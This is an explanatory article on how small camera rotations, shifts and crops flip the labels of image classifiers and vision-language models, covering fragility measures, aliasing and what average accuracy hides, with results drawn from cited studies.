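# Predicting which image classifications will fail when the view changes, and what this means for deploying vision models

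## What does it mean for an image classification to be fragile?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "bird" or "airplane". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which combine many simple calculations whose settings come from training on labelled photographs. Hospitals use classifiers to sort scans, and factories use them to inspect parts. Developers usually rate a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test photographs it labels correctly, using photographs that were kept out of training.

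An image classification is fragile if a small change in view, such as tilting the camera a few degrees or moving it slightly to the left, would change the label even though a person would still name the same object. Accuracy doesn't measure fragility, because it only counts how many photographs in a collection were labelled correctly. *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (Zhong, Tian and Ray, 2020) shows two photographs of birds that the same network labelled correctly, so both count equally towards its accuracy. The network labelled rotated copies of the first bird as an airplane, a cat and a dog, but it still labelled the second as a bird under all the same rotations.

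Vision-language models, a newer kind of system that answers written questions about an image, are fragile too. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025), one model answered "yes" when asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, and "no" after the picture was shifted two pixels to the left.

### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph reaches the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The output of the second-to-last layer is the feature vector, the network's internal summary of the image, typically several hundred to two thousand numbers long. The last layer uses the feature vector to compute a raw score, or logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit becomes the label.

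A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Take a network with only three classes, and suppose that a photograph of a bird produces these logits:

| Class | Logit | e to that power | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird | 3.0 | 20.1 | 0.67 |
| Airplane | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.24 |
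| Cat | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.09 |

The label is "bird". The confidence, or maximum softmax probability, is the highest probability in the output, here 0.67. The margin is the gap between the two highest logits, here 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0. Confidence and margin usually move together, but not always. If the cat logit rose to 2.0, the confidence would drop to 0.58 and the margin would still be 1.0.

Suppose rotating the photograph slightly changes the logits to 2.2 for bird, 2.6 for airplane and 1.1 for cat. The rotated copy is now labeled "airplane" instead of "bird", and this change of label is called a flip. The bird logit fell by 0.8 and the airplane logit rose by 0.6, which together is more than the original margin of 1.0. Kalita and Singh (2026) prove in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that a flip can happen only if the margin is no larger than the change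 in the winning logit plus the largest change in any other logit. A large enough margin therefore protects the label, but how large it needs to be depends on how far the rotation moves the logits, which can't be determined from the original image alone.

A confidence of 0.67 does not necessarily mean a 67% chance of being right, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) warned in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Softmax uses a fast-growing exponential, so a small increase in a logit can raise the probability sharply. Their classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, had an average confidence of 80% on the images it got wrong. Confidence was still useful for ranking, because correct answers tended to have higher confidence than wrong ones.

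### What a camera changes

A spatial variation changes where or how an object appears in the frame without changing the correct label. A variant is a copy of an image with one such change applied (Zhong and colleagues call this a neighbour).

Roll is rotation of the camera about its line of sight, so that the horizon tilts. How much of it to expect depends on the use. For a camera on an aircraft, *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) takes ±2° as ordinary turbulence and ±30° as the limit of evasive manoeuvres. Roll and shift together are easy to write down. With the centre of the image as the origin, a rotation by an angle θ followed by a shift of a pixels across and b pixels along the other axis moves the pixel at (x, y) to

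x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ + a

y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ + b

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) used this formula in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, with rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, and Zhong and colleagues adopted the same ranges. Software that rotates a finished picture has to fill the empty corners, often with black, but a photo taken with a tilted camera has no empty corners.

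Some experiments use cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. Shifman and Weiss (2024) point out in *Lost in Translation* that when a real camera turns slightly, part of the scene leaves the frame and a new part enters. They imitate this by cropping a 224-pixel window from a 256-pixel image and moving the window. A network built to ignore cyclic shifts can still fail on realistic ones.

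Cropping keeps only part of the frame, and zooming changes the size of the object within it. Changes in viewpoint are the hardest to produce, since walking around an object exposes surfaces that the first photograph doesn't show. Some viewpoints also carry much less information than others. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) calls a viewpoint "accidental" when it hides the object's structure, and gives the example of a painting seen from such an angle.

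### When the label survives

All of this assumes that the correct label stays the same when the view changes. If the correct label changes, the network is right to change its answer, and a test that counts the new answer as an error is wrong.

Changing the view can change an image's correct label, and digits are the standard example. A 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) removed rotations when training a network on photographs of house numbers. It also removed sideways shifts, because an 8 pushed half out of the frame looks like a 3. Most photographs can be changed more than this without changing the label. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) treats rotations of 1° to 30° as helpful for most classification tasks and large angles as unsafe for text and digits. Nobody has a formula for where the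 safe range ends. Engstrom and colleagues note that a rigorous definition of "visually similar" would need a formal account of human perception.

A crop can remove the object altogether. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) estimated that 8% of the random crops developers routinely use in training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, did not overlap the labelled object. A crop can also show something else that deserves its own label, such as the barn behind an ox. Whether a change of view should change the answer also depends on the task. Rosenfeld and colleagues observe that rotating a picture should not affect the answer to "Is there an elephant in the room?" but may well affect the answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?"

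Researchers deal in different ways with the possibility that altering an image changes its correct label. Zhong and colleagues assume that variants keep their label, which they describe as standard in the literature. That seems mostly reasonable for moderate rotations and shifts of three pixels. Shifman and Weiss test only images whose object stays fully visible in every crop. Kalita and Singh had a vision-language model label 360 altered images and 60 unaltered ones without showing it the original labels. The model gave the original class every time, though their rotation was only 2°.

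The most careful check comes from *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019), which used neighbouring video frames as natural variants. Four reviewers looked at more than 71,000 pairs of frames, at most about 0.3 seconds apart, and accepted only 81% as similar and correctly labelled. For one representative network, the rejected frames accounted for only a small part of the measured loss of accuracy. Discarding them reduced the loss by 1.8 percentage points on one dataset and 1.1 on the other, to 14.6 and 8.2 points.

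### Counting correct variants

Neighbour accuracy measures fragility. It is the share of an image's variants, including the original, that a given model classifies correctly. For example, with one original and five other variants, neighbour accuracy is 5/6 (83.3%) if the model labels five of the six images correctly, and 1/6 (16.7%) if it labels only one correctly. Real measurements use more variants, but angles and offsets are continuous, so the variants are always a sample and the result has some sampling error.

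An image is fragile if its neighbour accuracy falls below a stated cutoff. Zhong and colleagues use cutoffs of 0.75 and 0.50. An image with four correct answers out of six (0.67) is therefore fragile at 0.75 and robust at 0.50. The bird that was misclassified as an airplane, a cat and a dog had a neighbour accuracy of 0.49, so it is fragile at both cutoffs, while the other bird scored 1.

Fragility depends on the image, the model and the range of variations together, so "fragile image" is shorthand. A bird photo that is fragile under larger rotations might not be fragile for a camera that never rolls by more than 2°.

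### Correct and stable are different properties

A prediction is correct if it matches the true label. It is stable if variants receive the same label as the original, whatever that label is. Consistency measures stability: it is the probability that a randomly chosen variant keeps the label predicted for the original. Neighbour accuracy compares the model with the truth, and consistency compares the model with itself. The two come apart as soon as the original answer is wrong, as in these four invented cases, each with a true label of "bird":

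| Original | Five variants | Combination | Neighbour accuracy | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird | 5 bird | Correct and stable | 6/6 | 5/5 |
| Bird | 1 bird, 2 airplane, 1 cat, 1 dog | Correct but unstable | 2/6 | 1/5 |
| Airplane | 5 airplane | Stable but wrong | 0/6 | 5/5 |
| Airplane | 4 bird, 1 airplane | Wrong and unstable | 4/6 | 1/5 |

The stable-but-wrong image has the lowest possible neighbour accuracy, so it counts as fragile by the definition above, even though its label never changes. The model is more accurate on variants of the wrong and unstable image than on the original. Flips towards the right answer are common. In *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), a test of models that locate items on a computer screen, a change of visual style flipped 698 of 4,680 predictions, making 378 worse and 320 better.

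A company running a classifier on new photographs normally has no true labels. It can run the model on several variants of each photograph and average or compare the answers, a technique called test-time augmentation. Comparing the answers shows whether a prediction is stable, but not for certain whether it is correct. The company might then use selective prediction, letting the model answer some inputs and passing the rest to a person or a fallback system. If it passes on only the inputs with unstable predictions, it will accept every prediction that is stable but wrong.

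How common stable errors are depends on the task. They were common in one of Kalita and Singh's tests, where a network classified only 62.9% of retinal scans correctly but kept the same label under 91.3% of small alterations. Even if only wrong predictions had flipped, they would have kept their label more than 70% of the time. Many of the errors were on drusen, deposits under the retina that made up 8% of the training data and a quarter of the test data. The network recognised only 12% of the drusen cases. The 2° rotation left these tiny images unchanged, so only alterations such as noise, blur and compression had any effect. The result therefore shows that stable errors can be common in an image classifier, but it does not measure how common they are under rotation.

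*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) reports a fuller count for text, from two language models that answered financial exam questions in several equivalent forms. Sixty percent of the wrong answers were highly consistent across those forms. Consistent answers were still wrong less often than inconsistent ones, about 6% of the time compared with about 34%. But most answers were consistent, so even this low error rate produced most of the errors. The percentages may differ for photographs, but the same arithmetic applies to any model whose answers are mostly stable.

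### Average case and worst case

Neighbour accuracy and consistency are averages. Worst-case accuracy is a stricter measure, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under *every* variation in an allowed range. The image with five correct answers out of six (83.3%) counts as a failure under this measure.

A model's worst-case accuracy can be far below its average accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues tested a standard ImageNet classifier that was right on 76.0% of unaltered images and 63.4% of images given a random rotation and shift. When they tried a grid of 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each image and counted any error as a failure, accuracy fell to 31.4%. With only ten random combinations per image, it was 47.8%. A less thorough search can miss failures and make the model look more robust than it is. Average accuracy has a different weakness, because it depends on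 someone's judgment of how likely each variation is.

Whether to measure fragility by the chance of failure under random changes or by the single most damaging change depends on what goes wrong in practice. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that the chance of failure is more relevant to real applications. That seems right for a scanner whose images vary by accident, but less convincing where an attacker can choose the angle or where one bad frame is enough to cause harm. Shankar and colleagues had the risk from one bad frame in mind when they scored each network on the worst frame within ten frames of the original.

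### Scoring a detector

Suppose a tool that flags fragile images checks 1,000 photographs, 200 of which are fragile. It flags 150, and 120 of those are fragile. Precision is the share of flagged images that are fragile, 120/150 = 0.80. Recall is the share of fragile images that the tool flags, 120/200 = 0.60. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / (0.80 + 0.60) = 0.69, which is high only if precision and recall are both high.

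Many tools produce a score and leave the user to choose the threshold for flagging an image. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the score without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, here a fragile image, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93 for the CIFAR-10 classifier that was 80% confident in its mistakes.

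F1 depends heavily on how many images are fragile. A useless tool that flags every image as fragile gets an F1 of 0.33 when 200 of the 1,000 photographs are fragile, and 0.89 when 800 are. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases.

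## How often does a rotation or a small shift change the answer, and why?

In recent tests, moving the frame by one pixel changed a classifier's label for about 2% to 6% of photographs. Rotations change more labels, and choosing the most damaging angle and position can more than halve a network's accuracy. Researchers have measured these effects since at least 2015, first on image classifiers and more recently on models that answer questions about pictures, but they agree less about the causes.

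### Rotations of up to 30 degrees

Engstrom and colleagues (ICML 2019) tested ImageNet images under every combination of 25 shifts and 31 rotation angles. The model classified 76.0% of the original images correctly, but only 31.4% under every combination. Rotations caused more errors than shifts. For shifts alone, 60.4% of images were classified correctly every time, compared with 45.0% for rotations alone. Accuracy fell much further on CIFAR-10, which has smaller images, from 92.6% to 2.8% under combined shifts and rotations.

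In these tests, part of a shifted or rotated picture fell outside the frame, so missing content might have caused the errors. To check, Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested other networks on pictures with a black margin wide enough to keep everything in view. ImageNet accuracy fell even further with the margin, from 73.6% to 46.6% under random changes and to 15.4% under the full search, so missing content can't be the main explanation.

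A network could also mislabel an image at one angle and label it correctly at angles on either side. As a result, a standard search method that starts from a random setting and keeps moving in whichever direction increases the network's error missed many failures. ImageNet accuracy under this search was 63.1%, about twice the figure from the full search. Testing a classifier at only 0° and 30° therefore reveals little about how it will perform on a camera that rolls by up to 30°. Most images failed at only a few of the 775 combinations, but a sizeable minority failed at a fifth of them or more.

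Engstrom and colleagues also asked whether an existing defence would help. Many researchers had trained networks to resist pixel noise, meaning tiny changes to the brightness of each pixel that an attacker chooses in order to cause an error. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network with this training did worse than an ordinary one under the full search of rotations and shifts, at 1.2% against 26.0%. On CIFAR-10 it did slightly better, 6.0% against 2.8%, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 12 points lower. (They did not try this on ImageNet.)

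Pixel noise changes every pixel's value slightly, while a small rotation moves edges and can turn a white pixel black, even though a person would hardly notice the difference. Training against pixel noise therefore doesn't expose a network to the changes a rotation makes. When Engstrom and colleagues applied both at once, the total loss of accuracy was roughly the sum of the losses from each alone.

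### A single pixel

Much smaller changes can also flip a label. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six publicly available networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test, they cut a random square out of each photograph and resized it to fit the network, then moved the square diagonally by one pixel and repeated the process. The label changed for about 5% to 14% of images. In another test, they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, which changed up to 29% of labels. They applied the same shift to every image rather than searching for one that would change the label.

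A version of the ResNet-50 network from one software library changed its label for 6% of the cropped images, while a version from another library did so for 14%. Fragility therefore depends on more than the network's design, and a published figure for "ResNet-50" may not apply to the copy a company has downloaded.

Shifman and Weiss repeated the one-pixel test in 2024 with newer networks and with the realistic, cropped shifts described earlier. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt learned from labelled ImageNet photographs. OpenCLIP learned from two billion pairs of images and captions, and DINOv2 from a very large collection of images without labels. AFC is a network whose design guarantees the same answer under wrap-around (cyclic) shifts. All figures are percentages of a sample of 1,000 images:

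| Model | Accuracy | Label kept, random shift of 1 pixel | Label kept, random shift of up to 9 pixels | Label kept under every 1-pixel shift | Label kept under every shift of up to 9 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 94.5 | 91.6 | 86.5 | 69.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5 | 97.9 | 96.3 | 94.4 | 85.7 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 85.4 | 65.3 |
| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 97.6 | 95.9 | 93.5 | 84.2 |
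| AFC | 74.9 | 99.1 | 96.6 | 97.3 | 87.7 |

The third and fourth columns give consistency. The last two give a worst-case measure that counts unchanged labels, whether or not they are correct, so these columns do not measure worst-case accuracy.

DINOv2 changes its label less than half as often as ResNet-50 under a random one-pixel shift, but for one image in six, some shift of up to nine pixels still changes it. Training on a huge collection of images does not seem to be enough to prevent these changes, since OpenCLIP was no steadier than ResNet-50. That comparison is a little unfair to OpenCLIP, because Shifman and Weiss labelled its images by looking up similar training images but gave most of the other networks a trained last layer. OpenCLIP was also the least accurate network in the table, and more accurate classifiers tend to change their labels less often.

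### Why wrap-around shifts look too good

AFC would score 100% in the last four columns if the shifts wrapped around. A wrap-around shift keeps every pixel, moving those pushed off one edge to the opposite edge. If the network's calculations also wrap around at the edges, they produce the same numbers in a shifted order, and averaging over all positions at the end removes the effect of the order. A realistic shift removes some pixels and adds others, so this guarantee no longer holds. AFC changed its label for 2.7% of images under at least one realistic one-pixel shift, and for 12.3% when the shifts could reach nine pixels.

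### Features change more than labels

Shifman and Weiss also measured changes in the feature vector. They used it to find the most similar picture among 1,300 images of the same class, then shifted the original by one pixel and searched again. At least one of the one-pixel shifts changed the closest match for 38% of images with DINOv2 and 43% with OpenCLIP. The "approximately 40%" in the study's abstract refers to these changes, but readers could easily mistake it for a rate of label changes.

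A changed feature vector does not always change the label, because an image with a large margin can keep its label even when its features move quite a lot. The top search result can change more easily, because among 1,300 pictures of golf balls the best and second-best matches may be almost tied, even though both show golf balls. A company that sorts photographs into classes should therefore look at the label figures, and one that searches for similar images should look at the retrieval figures.

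### Models that answer questions about images

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest measurements, which cover vision-language models. It gave Qwen3-VL-2B, a small openly available model, multiple-choice questions about pictures, then altered the pictures and asked again. Wrap-around shifts changed 6.2% of the model's answers and rotations changed 12.2%. For both kinds of change, about 17% of pictures had at least one changed answer. These shares are similar because, judging by the counts, each picture got eight shifts but only two rotations, and testing more variants of a picture makes at least one failure more likely.

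Within each of three model families, the larger versions gave more correct answers but were no less likely to change an answer when the picture was altered. For Gemma-3, the share of pictures with at least one changed answer rose from 47% in the 4-billion-parameter version to 67% in the 12-billion one (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). Some of the alterations wrote misleading text over the picture, so these figures do not isolate the effect of spatial changes. The model whose answers changed least, a small version of LLaVA, got only 33% of the questions right. A model whose answers depend little on the picture would also rarely change them when the picture is altered.

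Wani and colleagues emphasise that a model's internal representation can move a long way while its answer stays the same. Their strongest evidence comes from the text overlays. But shifts moved the representation by only about 4% of the typical distance between unrelated images and still changed 6% of answers, while rotations moved it by about 9% and changed 12%. Since such small movements changed these answers, the model was probably already close to giving a different answer for many images.

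Other results look more reassuring. *GeoBench* (2025), a test of geometry problems with diagrams, found that random rotations of up to 20° left the scores of several Qwen models almost unchanged. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) altered the pictures in a general question-answering test in 133 ways. For most of the nine models in their main comparison, between 65% and 90% of the mild alterations lowered accuracy by at most one point. The large drops came from a few alterations, mainly resizing and uneven stretching, which lowered accuracy by up to 34 points.

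Accuracy can stay nearly steady even when many individual answers change, though. In the tests by Wani and colleagues, rotations turned 390 correct answers into wrong ones and 262 wrong answers into correct ones, out of 6,986. Accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, although 9.3% of the answers had switched between right and wrong. For shifts, accuracy fell by 0.3 points and 4.7% of the answers switched. The unchanged *GeoBench* scores could therefore reflect either stable answers or switches that cancelled out.

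In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) provide what looks like the best evidence that rotation leaves the answer unchanged. They showed six vision-language models pairs of photographs, the second a copy of the first turned by 90°, 180° or 270°, and asked for the main object. All six models got every photograph right. But when asked whether rotating the first picture would produce the second, four of them scored between 50% and 78%, where guessing gives 50%. A model can evidently recognise an object without knowing how it has been turned. The other two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 99.5% and 92.7% on the rotation question.

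The perfect recognition scores are less informative than they seem, because the models always had the upright copy as well. They also chose from only seven objects, such as dog, guitar and house, whereas ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many easy to confuse. A fairer test would show only the rotated photograph and offer a long list of similar classes. Wani et al. and Saxena et al. tested only openly available models of modest size, so their figures may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

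### Aliasing

The most thoroughly tested explanation is aliasing, the distortion that arises when a system keeps too few samples of a detailed signal. Aliasing's effect is surprising because convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 were designed to give the same answer when the image shifts. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and performs the same calculation at each position, so if a bird moves one pixel to the right, the filter's responses should too. Many networks then average the responses over all positions, which should remove the effect of the bird's location.

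This reasoning fails because networks discard positions. To save computation, a layer may keep only every second response, which engineers call a stride of two. Suppose a filter responds only when a beak is exactly at its centre. Moving the beak one pixel, from a position the layer keeps to one it discards, removes the response. According to the sampling theorem from signal processing, discarding samples is safe only if the signal varies slowly enough that at least two samples remain for each cycle of its finest detail.

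The standard remedy is to blur the responses before discarding any. The following example, adapted from Azulay and Weiss, shows why this helps and why it isn't enough. The filter's response is a single 1, and the shifted image moves it one place to the left:

| Step | Original | Sum, original | Shifted | Sum, shifted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter response | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
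| Every second value, without blur | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 |
| Response after blur | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 16 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 |
| Every second value, after blur | 0 4 4 0 | 8 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 |
| Same values, with those below 5 set to zero | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 6 0 0 | 6 |

Without blur, the sum depends on where the beak is. Blur makes both sums 8. But networks also contain nonlinear steps, which treat large and small values differently. The last row imitates one of these steps, and this brings back the sharp detail that the blur removed, so the sums differ again.

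The effect builds up through the network's layers. Azulay and Weiss calculated that one of their networks, InceptionResNetV2, keeps only every 60th position in each direction by its last layers, so its answer is guaranteed to stay exactly the same for only one in 3,600 possible shifts. When they trained classifiers on the outputs of individual layers, a one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time for early layers and more often for deeper ones.

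In the best experiment, Azulay and Weiss removed the suspected cause by training two similar networks on CIFAR-10, one of which never discarded positions. Both were about 80% accurate, but the one that kept every position gave the same answer wherever they placed the picture on a black background. This is strong evidence that discarding positions causes the changes, at least for small pictures. Keeping every position takes too much computation for large ones. Networks with added blur still changed about 15% of their labels when the picture was small and on a black background, which is consistent with the last row of the example.

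Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, went further with a transformer, the kind of network behind most current vision models. They blurred before every reduction and handled the nonlinear steps at a higher resolution to create less false detail. Consistency under random wrap-around shifts rose from 91.4% to 99.5%, while accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 81.8%. The network also did better than the original under realistic shifts, but training took 487 hours instead of 69. They also changed several other things, including how the network treats borders and positions, so some of the gain may not come from less aliasing.

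They also tested a method that needs less computation and uses the image to choose which positions to keep. It was perfectly consistent for wrap-around shifts of whole pixels, but only 94.0% consistent when the shifts included half-pixels, and camera movement can shift an image by a fraction of a pixel.

### Patches and positions

Most vision transformers first cut the image into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and convert each patch into a list of numbers. Michaeli and Soudry point out that this is the same as a convolution that keeps only every 14th or 16th position, so it can cause aliasing at the first step. A one-pixel shift changes the content of every patch. Shifman and Weiss plotted DINOv2's probability for the correct class as they moved the frame one pixel at a time, and for some images it rose and fell in regular waves, which they attribute to the patches. These plots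 are individual examples, though, and patches alone can't explain how sensitive a network is to shifts. In Michaeli and Soudry's tests, an ordinary vision transformer lost more accuracy than any other network under realistic whole-pixel shifts, but it beat several networks with convolutional layers under shifts of a fraction of a pixel.

A transformer's main calculation ignores the order of the patches, so designers usually add a positional encoding, a set of numbers that identifies each patch's place in the frame. An object that moves to a different patch is then paired with different numbers, even if it looks the same.

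Positional information can persist in a model's features. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO Saw*, tried to predict a patch's location from its features alone, using microscope images of materials that look much the same everywhere. For DINOv2, a weighted sum of the features explained at least 80% of the variation in location. Its successor, DINOv3, also showed this positional bias, although its encoding is based on the relative positions of patches. CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces, showed much less. Replacing the positional encoding in the DINO models with one based only on the distance between patches reduced the bias.

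It is less clear that positional encodings cause labels to flip. Pawlowsky and colleagues studied features and the division of images into regions, not classification. If positional bias were a major cause of flips, we would expect DINOv2 to be less stable than OpenCLIP, but Shifman and Weiss found the opposite. The two models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't rule out an effect, but for now the argument for one is mostly theoretical.

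### Borders

Image borders can affect the answer. A shift changes what lies at the edge of the picture, and software has to fill any gaps a rotation leaves. Inside the network, filters near the edge also need values from beyond it, and many designs use zeros. The network therefore processes an object near the edge slightly differently from one in the middle.

AFC never changes its label when an image is shifted by whole pixels with wrap-around, so its label changes under realistic shifts must come from content entering or leaving the frame. A random one-pixel realistic shift changed AFC's label for about 1% of images and ResNet-50's for 5.5%. If the two networks are similarly sensitive to changes at the border, most of ResNet-50's label changes under one-pixel shifts have another cause.

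How the software fills the gaps matters more. Engstrom and colleagues found that networks trained with black corners lost a good deal of accuracy when tested with corners that contained a mirror image of the picture, and vice versa. A black margin made the full search more damaging on ImageNet but slightly less damaging on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 6.6% with the margin and 2.8% without. A test that rotates finished pictures therefore partly measures how artificial corners affect a network.

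### Centred, upright photographs

Aliasing explains why a network's design does not guarantee stability, but not why networks fail to learn it from training, which routinely includes random crops of each photograph. Azulay and Weiss argue that networks learn to ignore shifts only for pictures that resemble their training images. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle and fill the frame with it. When Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes of the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet, they found that almost every picture was a centred close-up of the dog's face. A network can do very well on such pictures without learning to recognise a small terrier in a corner.

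In one of several tests of this idea, they used feature vectors to compare each test photograph with its ten closest matches in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of photographs with very similar matches, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time. However, unusual photographs may be harder to classify, in which case their margins would be small for reasons unrelated to framing.

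Azulay and Weiss also varied the size of the picture on its background. Labels changed about 10% of the time when the picture was close to the network's standard input size, and about 30% of the time for the more modern networks when it was 100 pixels wide. Because the photograph stays the same, harder subjects can't explain the difference. But shrinking a photograph also destroys detail and makes a one-pixel shift larger relative to the object. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Azulay and Weiss trained a network on shrunken and shifted CIFAR-10 pictures. The network became more stable mainly for pictures altered in the same way, and they saw no sign that it had learned to ignore shifts in general.

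Photographers also hold their cameras level. Saxena and colleagues found that mirroring pictures from top to bottom did more harm than 39 of 42 severe alterations, including heavy noise and compression. They suggest that the models have learned to expect upright scenes. That is plausible, but mirroring also garbles any writing and can change the right answer to a question about which object is above another.

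Engstrom and colleagues provide firmer evidence for rotation. When they added randomly rotated and shifted pictures to the training of a CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy on randomly rotated pictures rose from 75.4% to 91.1%, so a lack of tilted training pictures had caused much of the problem. On ImageNet, the same training closed the gap between unaltered and randomly rotated pictures, but partly because accuracy on the unaltered ones fell by ten points. Worst-case accuracy, measured by the full search of rotations and shifts, rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%, and only training on the worst of several random variants raised it substantially. The framing of training photographs therefore explains the average loss on ImageNet better than it explains why so many images still have some angle and position at which the network fails.

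## What does average accuracy hide?

Two classifiers can have the same average accuracy but fail in very different patterns. Suppose each classifies 1,000 original images correctly and has a mean neighbour accuracy of 0.80. Every image has a neighbour accuracy of 0.80 for Model A, while for Model B, 600 images score 1.0 and 400 score 0.5.

Now suppose that each model receives one random variant of every image, and that a person has time to check 400 of the answers. The person picks the images with the lowest neighbour accuracy:

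| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected wrong answers | 200 | 200 |
| Images with neighbour accuracy below 0.75 | 0 | 400 |
| Expected wrong answers among the 400 checked | 80 | 200 |
| Expected wrong answers among the other 600 | 120 | 0 |
| Worst-case accuracy | 0% | 60% |

Flagging images is useless for Model A because all its images are equally likely to fail. The person might as well choose 400 at random. Changing the cutoff doesn't help, because a cutoff above 0.80 flags all 1,000 images and any other cutoff flags none. With Model B, the person can find every mistake by checking the 400 flagged images.

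Worst-case accuracy separates the two models, but it doesn't show how often an image fails. In *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) point out that a test that checks only whether an image ever fails gives the same result for an image that fails on 1% of small changes as for one that fails on 99%. They worked with random pixel noise, but the point also holds for rotations.

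### The spread of neighbour accuracy

Real models fall somewhere between A and B. To measure where, Zhong and colleagues trained nine networks, one for each pairing of three designs (VGG, ResNet and a wider ResNet) with three collections of small pictures: CIFAR-10, SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing). They used 50 variants of each image, each with a random rotation and shift within the ranges given earlier (30° and three pixels).

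These are the results for the test images, in percent, averaged over the three designs:

| Dataset | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on variants | Images below 0.75 | Images below 0.50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 73 | 42 | 20 |
| SVHN | 95 | 79 | 32 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93 | 63 | 66 | 27 |

Zhong and colleagues report the CIFAR-10 shares directly. The shares for the other two datasets can be calculated from the F1 scores and the counts of correct and false alarms they report for their tools that flag fragile images.

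On CIFAR-10, ResNet was right on 89.3% of the original images and VGG on 89.0%, so a developer comparing accuracy would see almost no difference between them. But by the same calculation, about 51% of the images were fragile for ResNet at the 0.75 cutoff, compared with 36% for VGG. Choosing the slightly more accurate network would mean over 1,400 more fragile images in a test set of 10,000.

Many of these fragile images are classified correctly in an ordinary accuracy test. The CIFAR-10 networks got about 10% of the original images wrong. Even if all of those were fragile, at least 32% of the test images were fragile but classified correctly in their original form.

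The spread on CIFAR-10 is closer to Model B's than to Model A's, since most images had very high neighbour accuracy and a sizeable minority had low scores. The 20% of images below 0.50 failed on more than half of their variants, and the next 22% failed on more than a quarter. Together they account for at least 57% of all wrong answers on variants, and probably much more. Flagging is therefore useful here, although few operators could have a person check 42% of their images. Flagging only the images below 0.50 is more practical, but it misses the 22% that fail on between a quarter and a half of their variants.

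These shares would probably be lower for a network trained on tilted pictures, as the training experiments by Engstrom and colleagues suggest. None of the nine networks trained on tilted pictures. The CIFAR-10 networks trained on pictures randomly shifted by up to two pixels, and the others on unaltered pictures.

However, training a model on an image does little to prevent errors on variants of that image. On CIFAR-10, 40% of the training images were fragile at the 0.75 cutoff and 16% at the 0.50 cutoff, percentages almost as high as in the test set.

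Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern when a network steers a simulated car. They added artificial rain or fog to the road scenes and counted a steering angle as correct if it stayed within a tolerance. Among the scenes that one network handled correctly without rain or fog, 45.8% had a neighbour accuracy below 0.75.

### Differences between classes

Developers who distrust an overall average often look at the accuracy of each class, and the differences can be large. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) reports that when ImageNet photographs were turned by 90°, accuracy fell by 55% for vehicles and 50% for buildings, but by only 4% for invertebrates. The training photographs showed invertebrates at many angles, whereas vehicles and buildings were nearly always upright. Round objects such as balls also did well, because they look much the same when turned.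 A quarter turn is much larger than the rotations in most of the tests above, so these results are of little use for estimating the loss when a camera tilts by a few degrees.

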